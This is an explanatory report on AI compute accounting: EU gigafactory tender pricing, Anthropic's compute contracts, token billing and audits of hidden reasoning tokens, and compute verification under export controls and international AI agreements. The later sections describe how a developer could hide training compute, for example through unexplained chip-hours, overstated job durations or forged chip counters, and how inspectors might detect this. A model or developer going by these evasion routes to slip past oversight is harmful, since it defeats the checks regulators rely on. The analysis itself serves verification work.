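Suppose the 12,500 B200s in a gigafactory lose 12% of their speed to the network and another 5% to heat. In a simplified version of the unit, each chip would count as:

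3.20 × 0.88 × 0.95 = 2.68 H100-equivalents

The gigafactory would then have about 33,400 H100-equivalents instead of 40,000, and would fall short of the tender's minimum.

The tender's formula and Li and colleagues' benchmarks can rate the same chip very differently. AMD's MI300X scores about 1.46 on the formula but 0.89 in the benchmarks. If the benchmarks are right, a buyer using the formula would pay 64% more for each unit of useful computing than it thought. Nvidia's H20 scores about 0.29 on the formula, compared with 0.75 in the benchmarks.

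But their employer, KunlunMeta, gains from some of the results. Its measured ratings for two Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend 910B and Muxi's C500, are about 45% higher than their data sheets imply. Those chips are in six of the ten servers at the site it studied, so the new ratings increase the computing capacity it can claim for most of its own machines. The results might still be correct, but an outside laboratory should repeat the tests before anyone uses the ratings to set payments.

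The network evidence is also limited. Li and colleagues report that communication among eight H100s ran at 87% efficiency with 64-megabyte messages and 93% with 2-gigabyte ones. This suggests the discount should depend on the job. But their list of the site's ten servers includes no H100 machine, so it is unclear how the test relates to the rest of the study.

The name "SCU" could cause trouble in a contract because Li and colleagues count at least five other public uses of it in AI computing. For example, the exchange operator CME and the data company Silicon Data define an SCU as an H100 running 16-bit arithmetic for an hour. The Chinese company DataCanvas bills in DCUs, each equal to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second for an hour. One H100-hour at peak speed is about 3.2 DCU.

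A fixed formula is still the better way to choose among bids, because the gigafactories do not exist yet and rival bidders can check one another's arithmetic. Measurement makes more sense once the machines are running. EuroHPC already plans a technical audit before the first payment, and the June slides list training and inference benchmarks among the criteria for judging bids. EuroHPC could run the same benchmarks at the audit and lower the payments if the chips fell short, but it would need to announce this rule in advance so that consortia could account for the risk in their prices.

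### From a price to a number of hours

To compare bids, EuroHPC divides the price of an hour on each chip by the chip's score:

normalised price = price per chip-hour ÷ index score

Suppose a Lot 2 consortium offers an hour on a B200 for €4.80 in layer 2 and €6.40 in layer 3. Dividing by 3.20 gives normalised prices of €1.50 and €2.00. With the 60:40 mix, the average is €1.70 per H100-equivalent hour.

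The cheapest bid gets 100 points for price, and the others get points in proportion:

price score = 100 × lowest normalised price ÷ this bid's normalised price

Price counts for a quarter of the final score. Size and service together count for another quarter, and the quality and finances of the project for half. If three consortia charge the same €4.80 and €6.40 for different Nvidia chips, the scores look like this:

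| Chip | Index score | Normalised price | Price score | Points towards the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 4.55 | €1.20 | 100 | 25.0 |
| B200 | 3.20 | €1.70 | 70.3 | 17.6 |
| B300 | 3.02 | €1.80 | 66.4 | 16.6 |

The B300 bidder would have to cut its prices by about 6% to match the B200 bidder, even if its customers preferred the B300.

A consortium with several types of chip adds up the hourly prices of all its chips and divides by their total H100-equivalents. This weights each type by the number of chips installed, not by the hours the public uses. A bidder could therefore offer a low price on many older chips and a high price on a few new ones that are in demand. The bid would look cheap, but public buyers would pay more than the advertised average if their users mostly chose the new chips. EuroHPC could prevent this by fixing each chip type's share of the hours in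 the specific contract.

The tender's table sets the H100 at 1.00, but its examples use scores such as 100 and 125. This makes no difference when EuroHPC compares bids, because the scale cancels out. But a normalised price copied from one scale into a contract that used the other would be wrong by a factor of 100.

At €1.70, the €400 million that the EU and the states initially spend on a Lot 2 gigafactory buys:

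€400 million ÷ €1.70 ≈ 235 million H100-equivalent hours

Over five years, that is about 47 million hours a year, or 13.4% of the capacity of a gigafactory with 40,000 H100-equivalents. If the buyers had instead put the same amount towards equipment worth €1.2 billion, a proportional share would have given them a third of the gigafactory's hours. To get as many hours through off-take, they would need a price of about €0.68 an hour. This comparison makes the upfront payment look slightly better than it is, because the buyers would pay years earlier and risk losing more if the project failed.

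The 2026 regulation makes access time proportional to guaranteed purchases as well as to capital. In its answers before the launch, EuroHPC also promised the public buyers a percentage of total capacity under either model. The contracts will have to reconcile that percentage with an hourly price, because the two can give very different numbers of hours.

The timing of the hours matters as much as the number. A training run on 20,000 H100-equivalents for 60 days uses 28.8 million hours, within the buyers' 47 million for the year. But it occupies half of the gigafactory for those 60 days, and the tender only requires the consortium to make its best efforts to provide such a large block. The consortium could deliver every hour the buyers had paid for, spread over the year, without ever giving them enough chips at once to train the model.

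### Adjusting the price for later purchases

Computing usually gets cheaper, so the tender includes a formula for updating the normalised price when the buyers sign contracts for the expansion:

new price = 0.8 × old price × inflation ratio × compute price ratio + 0.2 × old price

Each ratio compares an index's value at the time of the new contract with its starting value. The inflation index gives equal weight to EU producer prices for electronics and for energy. The compute index follows the public hourly prices of three AI chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google, adjusted for performance.

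If inflation is 4% and compute prices fall by 30%, the result is:

0.8 × 1.04 × 0.70 + 0.2 = 0.78

The buyers would pay €1.33 instead of €1.70, or 78% of the old price. They would receive only part of the market's price cut because a fifth of the price is fixed and inflation raises the rest.

| Change in inflation index | Change in compute index | New price as share of old | New price in the example |
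|---|---|---|---|
| +4% | −60% | 53% | €0.91 |
| +4% | −30% | 78% | €1.33 |
| +10% | none | 108% | €1.84 |
| +4% | +20% | 120% | €2.04 |

In the last two rows, the price per unit of performance rises above its original level, although the tender promises that it won't. The formula has no cap, so the framework contract needs one to keep that promise. The formula may also count some costs twice, because cloud companies may raise their prices when electricity becomes more expensive, which would push up both indexes.

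The compute index can rise even when no company raises its price, because it averages only the prices published at the time. These come from large cloud companies, smaller AI specialists and one research firm. Suppose three companies charge €4, €6 and €11 for an hour on the same chip, for an average of €7. If the cheapest stops publishing its price, the average rises to €8.50. Using the same companies at both dates would avoid this. Public prices also leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate, so the index might not reflect a fall in what those customers pay.

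The first contract has a price agreed in advance for its five years of service, and the formula applies to later contracts. If market prices fell by 30% a year, an hour that cost €1.70 at the start would be worth about €0.41 four years later. The buyers accept the risk of overpaying because a guaranteed income makes it easier for the consortium to borrow, but they would be wise to buy only part of their computing this way.

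### Where usage records can be kept

The tender protects users' files and also operational records, which can reveal a developer's work. A gigafactory must store and process data from its core operations only within the EU, under the law of a member state. This includes logs, metadata and telemetry (the readings machines send about their own operation). The consortium must also prevent foreign authorities from using their own laws to obtain this data.

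The rule protects European users mainly against governments and companies outside the EU, not against the gigafactory's operator or other member states.

The tender makes a large exception for anchor customers, companies that buy enough capacity to help finance the project. They can include American cloud companies. An anchor customer may run its part of the gigafactory independently, and its services are exempt from the data location rules. The gigafactory must still prevent leaks from the underlying machines, and the consortium must still screen everyone who uses the capacity, including the anchor customer's own clients.

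If an American cloud company rents 20,000 of a gigafactory's 40,000 H100-equivalents, the gigafactory's record of supplying them should stay in the EU because it belongs to the core operation. The cloud company's record of which client used them could apparently go to the United States. The tender does not specify how to treat a log that serves both purposes, such as one that lists each client's jobs on each chip.

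The June slides described a stricter framework contract, under which consortia would keep all data in the EU. If the signed contracts keep that wording without an exception, they will conflict with the tender. According to the slides, consortia that buy American chips must also comply with US restrictions on how the chips are used. If US officials asked for usage records as proof, a consortium would have to satisfy the officials without sending protected data abroad.

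The exception also makes it harder to check whether a gigafactory has promised the same chips twice, because the Union's auditors may have no right to see an anchor customer's accounts. The contracts could require every large customer to confirm its total hours each month, without naming its clients or describing their jobs.

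## Buying capacity and tokens from another developer, 2023 to 2026

AI developers also buy computing from one another, under contracts far larger than the EU's. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is the best-documented buyer because it had to disclose its main contracts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell it computing, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

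In October 2025 Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) reports that the deal was worth "tens of billions of dollars" and that Google had already invested about $3 billion in Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic announced another agreement, with Google and the chipmaker Broadcom, for several gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027 (Anthropic, 2026).

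The first three rows below come from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on a draft of the share prospectus. The last comes from IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, which used a later version.

| Supplier | Stated sum | Period | What Anthropic owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | The full sum, even if it uses less |
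| Amazon | $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Similar terms |
| Microsoft | $31.4bn | November 2026 to May 2033 | The full sum, unless Microsoft breaks the contract and fails to put it right |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | to 2029 | A monthly fee, until either side cancels |

### Paying for capacity, used or not

The Google contract combines a meter with a minimum. Google adds up what Anthropic spends at the contract's prices, and Anthropic pays any shortfall:

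total payment = metered spending or the commitment, whichever is larger

If Anthropic used $100 billion of computing, it would pay for that plus $11.1 billion for which it would receive nothing. This arrangement resembles the off-take promises to the EU's gigafactories.

A contract like this has to specify how often the parties calculate the shortfall. Suppose a customer commits to $12 billion a year for two years, then spends $10 billion in the first and $14 billion in the second. The customer pays $26 billion if they settle every year, but $24 billion if they settle once at the end, because the second year's extra spending makes up for the first year's shortfall. The European Payments Union gave its members the same benefit by netting balances over time.

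The minimum commitment also affects whether a customer has a financial reason to check the meter. A customer that will end up far below its commitment pays the same total even if the supplier overstates its use. Once its use passes the commitment, it pays for every hour the supplier falsely adds.

SpaceX charges Anthropic a flat monthly fee for capacity at its two Colossus data centres. The fee was $1.25 billion, according to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic took all of the more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs at Colossus 1. If the fee had covered only those GPUs, it would have come to about $7.80 per GPU-hour, but it also covered capacity at the second data centre, so the real price was probably lower. After several amendments, the fee is due to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026.

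Flat fees leave little to dispute about usage, but either side can cancel the contract with 90 days' notice once the first non-cancellable periods end in January and March 2027. SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5, at the second data centre when it signed. If SpaceX cancelled to use the chips itself, Anthropic would have 90 days to replace them.

### What the supplier learns

To charge for metered use, a supplier has to record which chips the customer used and when. If the contract sets a minimum payment, the supplier needs the same record to calculate any shortfall, even in a year when the customer pays only the minimum. A competitor that receives this record can see when a long training run starts and finishes.

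To charge a flat fee, an operator only has to prove that the chips were available. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, counted $66.8 billion of future revenue from signed contracts, subject to delivering the service and keeping it available. That condition doesn't depend on what the customers run. An operator can still monitor the chips' power use, as in any pool, but it doesn't need to list the customer's hours on an invoice.

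Leasing further separates the roles of chip owner, chip user and data centre operator. In a deal described by Epoch AI, investors committed $34.5 billion in loans for more than a gigawatt of Google TPU systems. A dedicated company buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. That company has to track Anthropic's rent payments, and the data centre operator has to measure the racks' power draw, but neither has to meter individual jobs.

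Anthropic has also written software that distributes its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It aims to lower costs and depend less on one supplier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. As a result, each supplier sees only the work on its own machines. Anthropic does not publish how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026. Suppliers with hourly readings could make a much better estimate for their own machines.

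A cloud company that resells a developer's model learns more about the developer's customers than about its training. When a cloud company sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts all the revenue as its own, pays for the computing and gives the cloud company a share of the revenue, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The two companies therefore need a shared record of sales, and the cloud company learns how fast demand for a competitor's model is growing.

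Public accounts can also reveal a customer's identity. In its filing for the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX attributed 34.5% of its revenue to an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg soon reported was Anthropic.

### Rental indexes and futures

A fixed price that looks fair in 2026 may be far from the market price by 2033, so the parties could instead tie the price to a published index of rental prices. Markets Media's *CME, Silicon Data Offer First Compute Futures* (2026) reports that CME Group and Silicon Data announced a market in futures on such indexes in May 2026. CME Group (2026) scheduled trading to begin on 5 October, subject to regulatory review. One contract follows Silicon Data's index for the H100 and the other its index for the newer B200.

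Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month. The buyer and seller fix a price per GPU-hour, and when the contract ends, one pays the other the difference between that price and the index, with no computing delivered. Under CME Group's published terms, a one-cent change is worth $7.30 per contract, and traders can buy up to 36 months ahead.

Suppose a laboratory will need 1,000 H100s for a month next year and buys 1,000 contracts at $3.00. If the index rises to $3.60, it receives:

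1,000 × 730 × $0.60 = $438,000

If its supplier also charges $3.60, the rent is $2,628,000, and the payment the laboratory receives lowers its net cost to $2,190,000, or $3.00 an hour. But if the supplier charges $4.00, the laboratory pays a net $3.40 an hour. The payment fully protects the laboratory only if the index matches the price its supplier charges.

Matching is also the main difficulty in using an index to settle debts between pool members. Silicon Data's indexes track on-demand rentals, whereas large developers get much of their capacity under multi-year contracts. In a shortage, on-demand prices could double while the cost of running a long-reserved cluster stayed the same. A member that had borrowed 100,000 hours on that cluster would then owe twice as much money. Members may want this, since the lender most needs its chips during a shortage, but they should decide beforehand.

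The members would also have to agree on what an hour includes. A thousand H100s joined by fast links are worth more for training than a thousand scattered ones, and an hourly price may not cover the host's processors and storage. TPUs and other chips outside the two indexes would need a conversion factor, much as the EU's tender needs one to compare bids.

An index used for settlement needs published rules for missing prices and late corrections, and a publisher with no stake in the result. Silicon Data's backers include the trading firm DRW, so a pool's members would want assurance that traders can't influence the index. Contracts that run three years ahead are also a problem, because by late 2029 the H100 will be seven years old and few companies may still rent it out. An agreement that refers to the index should specify a successor chip and a way to convert old debts.

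### Why tokens don't add up

Instead of renting chips, many customers send text to another company's model and pay by the token. These sales have grown very quickly. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) cites Chinese government figures showing that the country's daily token use rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026. China's three mobile operators sell monthly token allowances like those for mobile data.

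The amount of text in a token varies between models because each developer uses its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Aun and colleagues ran 16 tokenizers on 1,012 sentences translated into 18 languages. The Malay sentences took 1.22 to 1.62 times as many tokens as the English ones, depending on the tokenizer. The Tamil sentences took 1.47 times as many with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer and 7.65 times as many with Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer.

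A document of 1,000 tokens in English would therefore be 1,470 tokens in Tamil on one model and 7,650 on the other. If the price per token is the same, processing the Tamil document would cost about five times as much on the second model. The gap is much smaller for code, where token counts for any given programming language varied by no more than 21% between tokenizers.

The computing needed per token also varies by model. In a simulation of four open models, the most demanding model used 3.09 times as much GPU time per token as the least demanding. If one developer owes another a million tokens on a large model and is owed a million on a small one, netting the two would cancel debts of very different value.

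Google and Microsoft each have a unit that puts tokens from different models on a common scale. Each unit works only for that company's own services, and neither has a procedure for settling with another seller. Aun and colleagues also found that a proposal for token futures had no practical way to measure its standard token.

### Paying for text the customer can't see

Since reasoning models became common, customers have also had trouble checking how many tokens they bought. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Most large providers charge for these steps at the same rate as the answer but hide them, partly because a competitor could use them to train its own model.

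*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the usage record for one request to OpenAI's o4-mini. The customer paid for 2,950 output tokens but could count only the 326 (11%) in the answer, because the other 2,624 were hidden.

A laboratory that rents chips can check the bill against its own job logs, but a buyer of reasoning tokens has only the provider's count, and the provider earns more if that count is high.

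### How CoIn checks a hidden count

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit that keeps the reasoning hidden from the customer. It relies on an auditor whom both sides trust and on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text. The auditor chooses the program that produces the embeddings, so the provider can't substitute its own.

The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks, for example of 256 tokens. For every token, it calculates one embedding of the token and another of the whole block, and joins the two into a fingerprint. It then puts each fingerprint through a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that changes completely if the data changes. It hashes these codes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single code remains. This structure is called a hash tree, and the last code is its root. The provider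 gives the auditor the root, which commits the provider to all the fingerprints.

A customer who doubts a bill can ask for an audit. By default, the audit starts with about 30% of the blocks and 10% of the tokens in each. The 2,624 hidden tokens here make up 11 blocks, so the audit would sample three blocks and about 78 tokens. For each sampled token, the provider hands over the fingerprint and the neighbouring codes on the path up to the root of the tree. The provider pads the tree to 4,096 places, so the path has 12 steps. The auditor recalculates the root from these codes and checks that it matches the one the provider submitted.

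Next the auditor tests whether the text looks relevant. One small neural network scores how well the sampled tokens fit their block, and another scores how well the block fits the answer. If the scores are high enough, the bill passes. Otherwise the audit continues with another block. If the bill still fails when no blocks remain, the auditor treats it as suspicious, and the customer can ask the provider to justify it by disclosing the reasoning.

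Sun and colleagues tested the method by adding false tokens to reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model. The best version detected up to 94.7% of the inflated bills on average when false tokens outnumbered real ones three to one, so that a customer who had used 10,000 hidden tokens was billed for 40,000. When false tokens made up 10% of the total, detection fell to 40.1%.

A customer could make up for some of this by auditing many bills. If each padded bill had a 40.1% chance of failing, independently of the others, auditing five of them would have a 92% chance of catching at least one. But honest bills can fail too. The network that compares blocks with answers misclassified about 12% of genuine samples, and the one that compares tokens with blocks misclassified about 17%. The full procedure's false alarm rate is different, because it gives an honest bill several chances to pass,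 but a customer would still need to look at the failure rate over many bills before accusing anyone.

The audit also reveals some information that the provider keeps secret. With blocks of 256 tokens, an honest provider exposed fingerprints from 38% of its blocks on average. When Sun and colleagues had a language model try to reconstruct the hidden text from such fingerprints, it recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording. A developer might accept this exposure to a neutral auditor, but probably not to one with ties to a competitor. Customers also cannot impose the audit, because the provider has to build the tree.

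### Predicting what the count should be

Wang and colleagues instead built PALACE, a small language model that lets the customer audit a bill without needing anything from the provider at the time of the audit. It uses the question and the answer to predict how many hidden tokens the answer took. The customer compares the prediction with the bill and flags the bill if the two are too far apart.

PALACE learns from examples that include the full reasoning, which the provider has to release in advance. After general training, it receives further training in each subject, with a reward for accurate predictions:

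reward = 1 − |predicted count − true count| ÷ true count

The reward can't fall below zero. If the true count is 2,400 and the model predicts 3,000, the reward is 0.75. A separate program identifies the subject of each new question and loads the matching version of the model.

These are the results for a version with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model):

| Subject | Predictions within 33% of the true count | Average error | Error in the total for all questions |
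|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 88% | 18% | 5% |
| Mathematics | 64% | 36% | 7% |
| Coding | 58% | 48% | 8% |
| Medicine | 60% | 34% | 17% |

For a single coding question, the prediction is almost useless because it is off by about half on average. Over a month, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. Even so, a customer with an accurate $1 million bill for hidden coding tokens could expect the prediction to differ from it by around $80,000. A 5% overcharge would be hard to distinguish from that error. The provider would also have to release new examples whenever it changed how long its model reasons.

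*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that audits of this kind can miss large overcharges. It recommends tying the count to evidence that the provider doesn't control.

Such evidence can come from attestation by protected hardware, a cryptographic proof that a particular model carried out the calculation, or an outsider running the request again. The last is the easiest to understand and perhaps the hardest for competitors to accept. The outsider would need a copy of the model, the developer's most valuable secret, and a record of the random choices made in generating the output. As with Haeberlen's replays of cloud logs, checking a small random sample would limit the extra computation, so the main obstacle is finding somebody whom a developer would trust with the model.

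### A unit that takes account of the model

Aun and colleagues deal with the other problem, which is that an honest count of tokens still isn't a fair measure. They propose a Reference Inference Unit (RIU). One RIU is the work of writing one token with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on one GPU, with 2,048 tokens of earlier text in memory and 32 requests running together. Every other model gets a published table of coefficients that converts its work into RIUs. In simplified form, a request costs:

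RIUs = a + b × input + c × input² + d × output + e × context × output

Input and output are token counts, and context is the amount of text the model must keep in memory as it writes. Images add further terms. The last term shown is missing from ordinary price lists, but it accounts for 42% of the cost of a typical job with 1,800 input tokens and 420 output tokens.

Customers still pay more in some languages under this unit, because it starts from each model's own token count. Aun and colleagues considered charging by content instead. They calculate that the charge for Tamil would then be wrong by at least 68% for at least one model, and operators might refuse to serve the language at a loss. They would rather publish how many extra tokens each model needs, so that customers can choose.

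### Dividing the cost of a shared step

No formula of this kind can match costs exactly, because requests share work. To write the next token for any number of requests, a chip reads the model's parameters from memory once, then reads each request's own data. Suppose the first step takes 30 units and the second takes 1 unit per request.

| Requests running together | Cost of the step | Cost per token |
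|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 38 | 4.75 |
| 32 | 62 | 1.94 |

Running 32 one-token requests costs 62 units if they run together and 992 if they run one after another. If a customer's charge depends only on its own requests, the bills must be the same in both cases, so they can't equal the cost in both. Aun and colleagues prove the general result that no meter can add up across requests, be independent of other customers' traffic and match the cost exactly. On one model and chip, a token cost 22.5 times as much with a single request running as with 70.

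Their answer is to keep the RIU fixed and recover the shared cost separately. A customer can reserve a minimum rate of tokens per second and pay for it whether or not it uses it. This payment covers the shared reading for those tokens, so the metered bill leaves it out. For tokens bought on demand, the operator charges the shared cost at the reference load of 32 requests and corrects it afterwards for the load it recorded:

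corrected shared cost = shared cost at reference load × 32 ÷ requests actually running

In the example, the shared cost at the reference load is 30 ÷ 32, or about 0.94 units per token. On a quiet night with eight requests, it is 3.75 units per token, so the operator adds the difference of 2.81 units.

In a simulation with five customers, charging by the token made the worst-treated customer pay 7.36 times as much per unit of GPU time as the best-treated one. RIUs cut the ratio to 2.39, and the correction for load reduced it to 1.06. Aun and colleagues set the simulation's main constants from measurements on three workstation GPUs, so the figures might differ in a large data centre.

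The correction makes a customer pay for an operator's unused capacity, and the operator also records how much went unused. Aun and colleagues concede that both of their meters belong to the operator and that customers would need an outside auditor. A record of the load also lets every customer see how busy the operator is, which could be useful to a competitor.

### Settling between operators

Two operators might serve each other's customers when one has no spare capacity, or when the law requires a request to stay in a particular country. Aun and colleagues borrow a method for this from mobile roaming. The home operator holds the customer's balance. The visited operator asks the home operator to confirm that the customer may use the service, runs the request and sends back a usage record. A clearing service checks the records, converts them to the same version of the RIU and nets the debts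 among all the operators.

Between reports the visited operator could be serving a customer with no money left. The operators therefore agree on a limit to this risk and work out how often to report:

longest interval = risk limit ÷ fastest rate of service

Four of the GPUs in the study can serve about 5,100 RIUs a second. With a limit of 100,000 RIUs, the reporting interval is 100,000 ÷ 5,100, or just over 19 seconds. At the four-hour interval used for mobile call records, the same GPUs could serve 73 million RIUs between reports. In the simulation, a customer who spread requests across three operators could overspend by 4.4% of its balance when they reported every 19 seconds, and by 603% when they reported every four hours.

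The operators may also use different versions of the coefficient table. In the simulation, settling without converting between versions produced errors of up to 448% in 95% of cases. The conversion is exact if the records include totals of the quantities in the formula. For example, suppose one request has 1,000 input tokens and another has 3,000. Their squares add up to 10 million. If the operator reported only two requests and 4,000 tokens, the clearing service would have to assume 2,000 each, which gives 8 million. If the operator also reports the sum of the squares, the service can calculate the right amount without seeing either request.

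Competitors can therefore settle accurately from a few totals per model instead of a log of every request. But they must first publish coefficients for each model, and the clearing service must hold back any debt for a model without them. In the simulation, which was deliberately difficult, the service held back the debts for nearly all the records that crossed between operators.

The coefficients also depend on the model's design, including how many parameters it uses for each token and how much memory its context takes up. Operators of open models can publish the coefficients freely, but a developer that keeps its design secret would, by publishing them, reveal to competitors roughly how large its model is and how much it costs to run.

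## Compute accounts as evidence under export controls and AI agreements, 2020 to 2026

A usage record used for billing can also show whether a developer stayed within a limit. The limit may come from existing export controls, which restrict who can use advanced chips, or from proposed international agreements on how developers train and run very large models. In either case, an inspector can use compute accounting, which compares the total computing a party used with the amount its declared uses explain.

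Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s. In a 30-day month of 720 hours they supply 72 million chip-hours. The developer's declared jobs, repairs and idle time add up to 69 million. At 40% of peak, the missing 3 million hours could perform:

3 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is over 40% of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same rate, a secret training run would reach it in about ten weeks, even though almost 96% of the hours were explained in each monthly account.

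In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and many co-authors asked AI laboratories to measure the computing used in a single project in great detail and report what they learned. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that cloud companies could keep records of large customers' use and help governments check it. Brundage and Heim then both worked with Baker, Kulp and colleagues on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which addresses the harder case of agreements between rival states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six "layers" of verification, three technical and three that depend on people.

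They chose to account for chips rather than electricity, algorithms or data. Electricity has too many other uses, and developers can easily hide algorithms and data because they take up so little space.

An inspector must check four things: that the declared jobs took place as described, that they complied with the rules, that known clusters did nothing else, and that there are no hidden clusters. Compute accounting deals with the third. A dishonest developer would evade whichever check was weakest, so even a very accurate account of known clusters helps little if the developer can hide a data centre. The developer could also split a violation, using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a known cluster and the same amount in a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each check to catch this.

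### Three ways to find missing hours

The most precise method takes readings from the chips themselves. Some chips already have secure boot, a protection that lets them start only with approved system software. That software could log the chip's activity and sign the log with a key that the owner can't read. The inspector would then see which programs ran and for how long. But the inspector has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and owners might have to replace chips whose protection was too weak. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions of this protection.

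The second method uses network taps, which copy the data that chips constantly exchange while working on a large job. Both sides would examine each tap before anyone installed it. They would then analyse the copied data on a small cluster that both had secured, to check that the chips ran only the declared job. Owners could add some taps to existing machines, but the strongest versions need new hardware around the chips. Researchers still have to work out how to do the analysis reliably.

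The third method measures the cluster from outside, with power meters or other sensors. Inspectors rerun part of each declared job on a secured cluster to check that it is genuine, and estimate how much computing the whole job needed. They then compare the sum of these estimates with the total implied by the sensors. At the H100's full rating of 700 watts, the 72 million hours in the example use 50.4 million kilowatt-hours, and the missing hours use 2.1 million. A sensor total accurate to within 2% would expose the gap, but one with a 5% margin of error would not.

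Baker and colleagues accept that small jobs could go undetected within such a margin. They limit their proposals to "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of advanced chips over several months. The missing hours equal about 4,200 chips running all month, which would be near the bottom of that range if the gap lasted several months.

A dishonest developer can also make the account balance by exaggerating how many hours its declared jobs took. Suppose its jobs ran at 40% of peak but it declares 36%. The jobs then needed only 62.1 million of the 69 million declared hours. In the other 6.9 million hours, the chips could perform 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost the EU's threshold in a single month, and even perfect chip-hour meters would not reveal it. To catch this, an inspector needs an independent estimate of the best speed each job could have reached, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved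 problems.

Their other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

A gap of 3 million hours could also have an innocent cause, such as a faulty log. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with a request for clarification, which can lead to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties.

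### Timing a chip's answers

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested what an inspector could learn without trusting the chip or its host computer. The H100 has no sealed log, and someone who controls the host can reset or forge the chip's counters. The researchers therefore gave chips tasks of a known size and timed the answers, which come late if a chip is busy with something else.

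They designed four tests:

| Test | What the chip must do | Part of the chip under load |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Try many inputs until one produces a code below a target | Memory and general-purpose cores |
| Delay puzzle | Square a large number repeatedly, each time starting from the last result | General-purpose cores |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply very large matrices | Tensor cores, which do most of a language model's arithmetic |
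| Memory check | Calculate a code from random data stored on the chip | Main memory |

In the first three, the inspector sets a minimum rate and checks whether the average answer time meets it. If a chip should solve ten puzzles a minute, the average has to be six seconds or less. The inspector also checks that the answers are right, which takes much less work than finding them.

On Nvidia's T4, an older and smaller chip, the hash puzzles took longer when a language model was also running on it, and a model with 7 billion parameters slowed them more than one with 1.1 billion. The matrix puzzles showed a similar pattern on an H100. Delay puzzles also slowed down when the chip was busy, and their timing varied much less from one puzzle to the next.

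Random variation in solving times can hide the small delays that small violations cause. The time to solve a hash puzzle follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its average, so the measured average over 100 puzzles is typically off by about 10%. An inspector would need about 2,500 puzzles for a 4% slowdown to be two standard errors from the expected average. To interpret the slowdown, the inspector would also need to know how much delay the declared job should cause.

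The memory check gave the clearest result. Monfared and colleagues filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable intervals of up to two minutes, they asked for a code calculated from many scattered parts of that data. If the owner had moved the data to the host computer to make room for a model, the chip had to fetch it over a slower link. In 550 measurements, the gap between response times with the data on the chip and with the data on the host was more than 350 milliseconds. When they ran a 72-billion-parameter model that did not fit in the H100's memory, it pushed out part of the test data, and the answers took visibly longer.

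They measured the overhead over ten-minute periods with language models running. The three kinds of puzzle increased power use, occupied memory and noticeably slowed the models. The memory check barely affected power use or speed, but it used 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory.

The memory check is best suited to chips that should be idle, because chips running declared work need their memory for that work. If the developer in the example claimed that the missing 3 million hours were idle time, an inspector could fill the memory of those 4,200 chips and check them at random.

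The test can identify a chip's model but not the individual chip, so a second H100 could respond in place of the first. Monfared and colleagues consider this acceptable. The loophole is limited because a spare H100 has room for only one 60-gigabyte set of data, so the owner would have to tie up one chip to free another for secret work.

The larger problem is that nobody knows the tests' error rates. Monfared and colleagues set no formal thresholds for passing or failing, and did not measure how often a compliant chip would fail or a busy one would pass. On the schedule they used, 4,200 chips would receive about 6 million memory checks a day, so one false alarm per million checks would mean about six false accusations a day. The researchers describe the results as statistical evidence rather than proof, and leave open how well the tests would work against an owner who had studied them.

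### When a bill can double as evidence

If the same record is used for billing and as evidence, a customer whose compute is capped has a reason to understate use, but the seller's reason to overstate it can counteract that.

Suppose an independent cloud company supplies the 72 million hours at Amazon's July 2026 price of $6.88 an hour. If it leaves 3 million hours off the bill to help the customer evade a cap, it loses $20.6 million in revenue. If it bills for hours the customer never had, the customer has reason to object, because it would overpay and might appear to have broken the cap. A bill that both sides have accepted is therefore fairly good evidence.

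The type of contract makes a big difference, though:

| Arrangement | What the supplier loses by omitting 3 million hours |
|---|---|
| Payment by the hour | $20.6 million |
| Minimum commitment, with use still below it | Nothing |
| Flat monthly fee | Nothing |
| Developer uses its own chips | There is no outside supplier |

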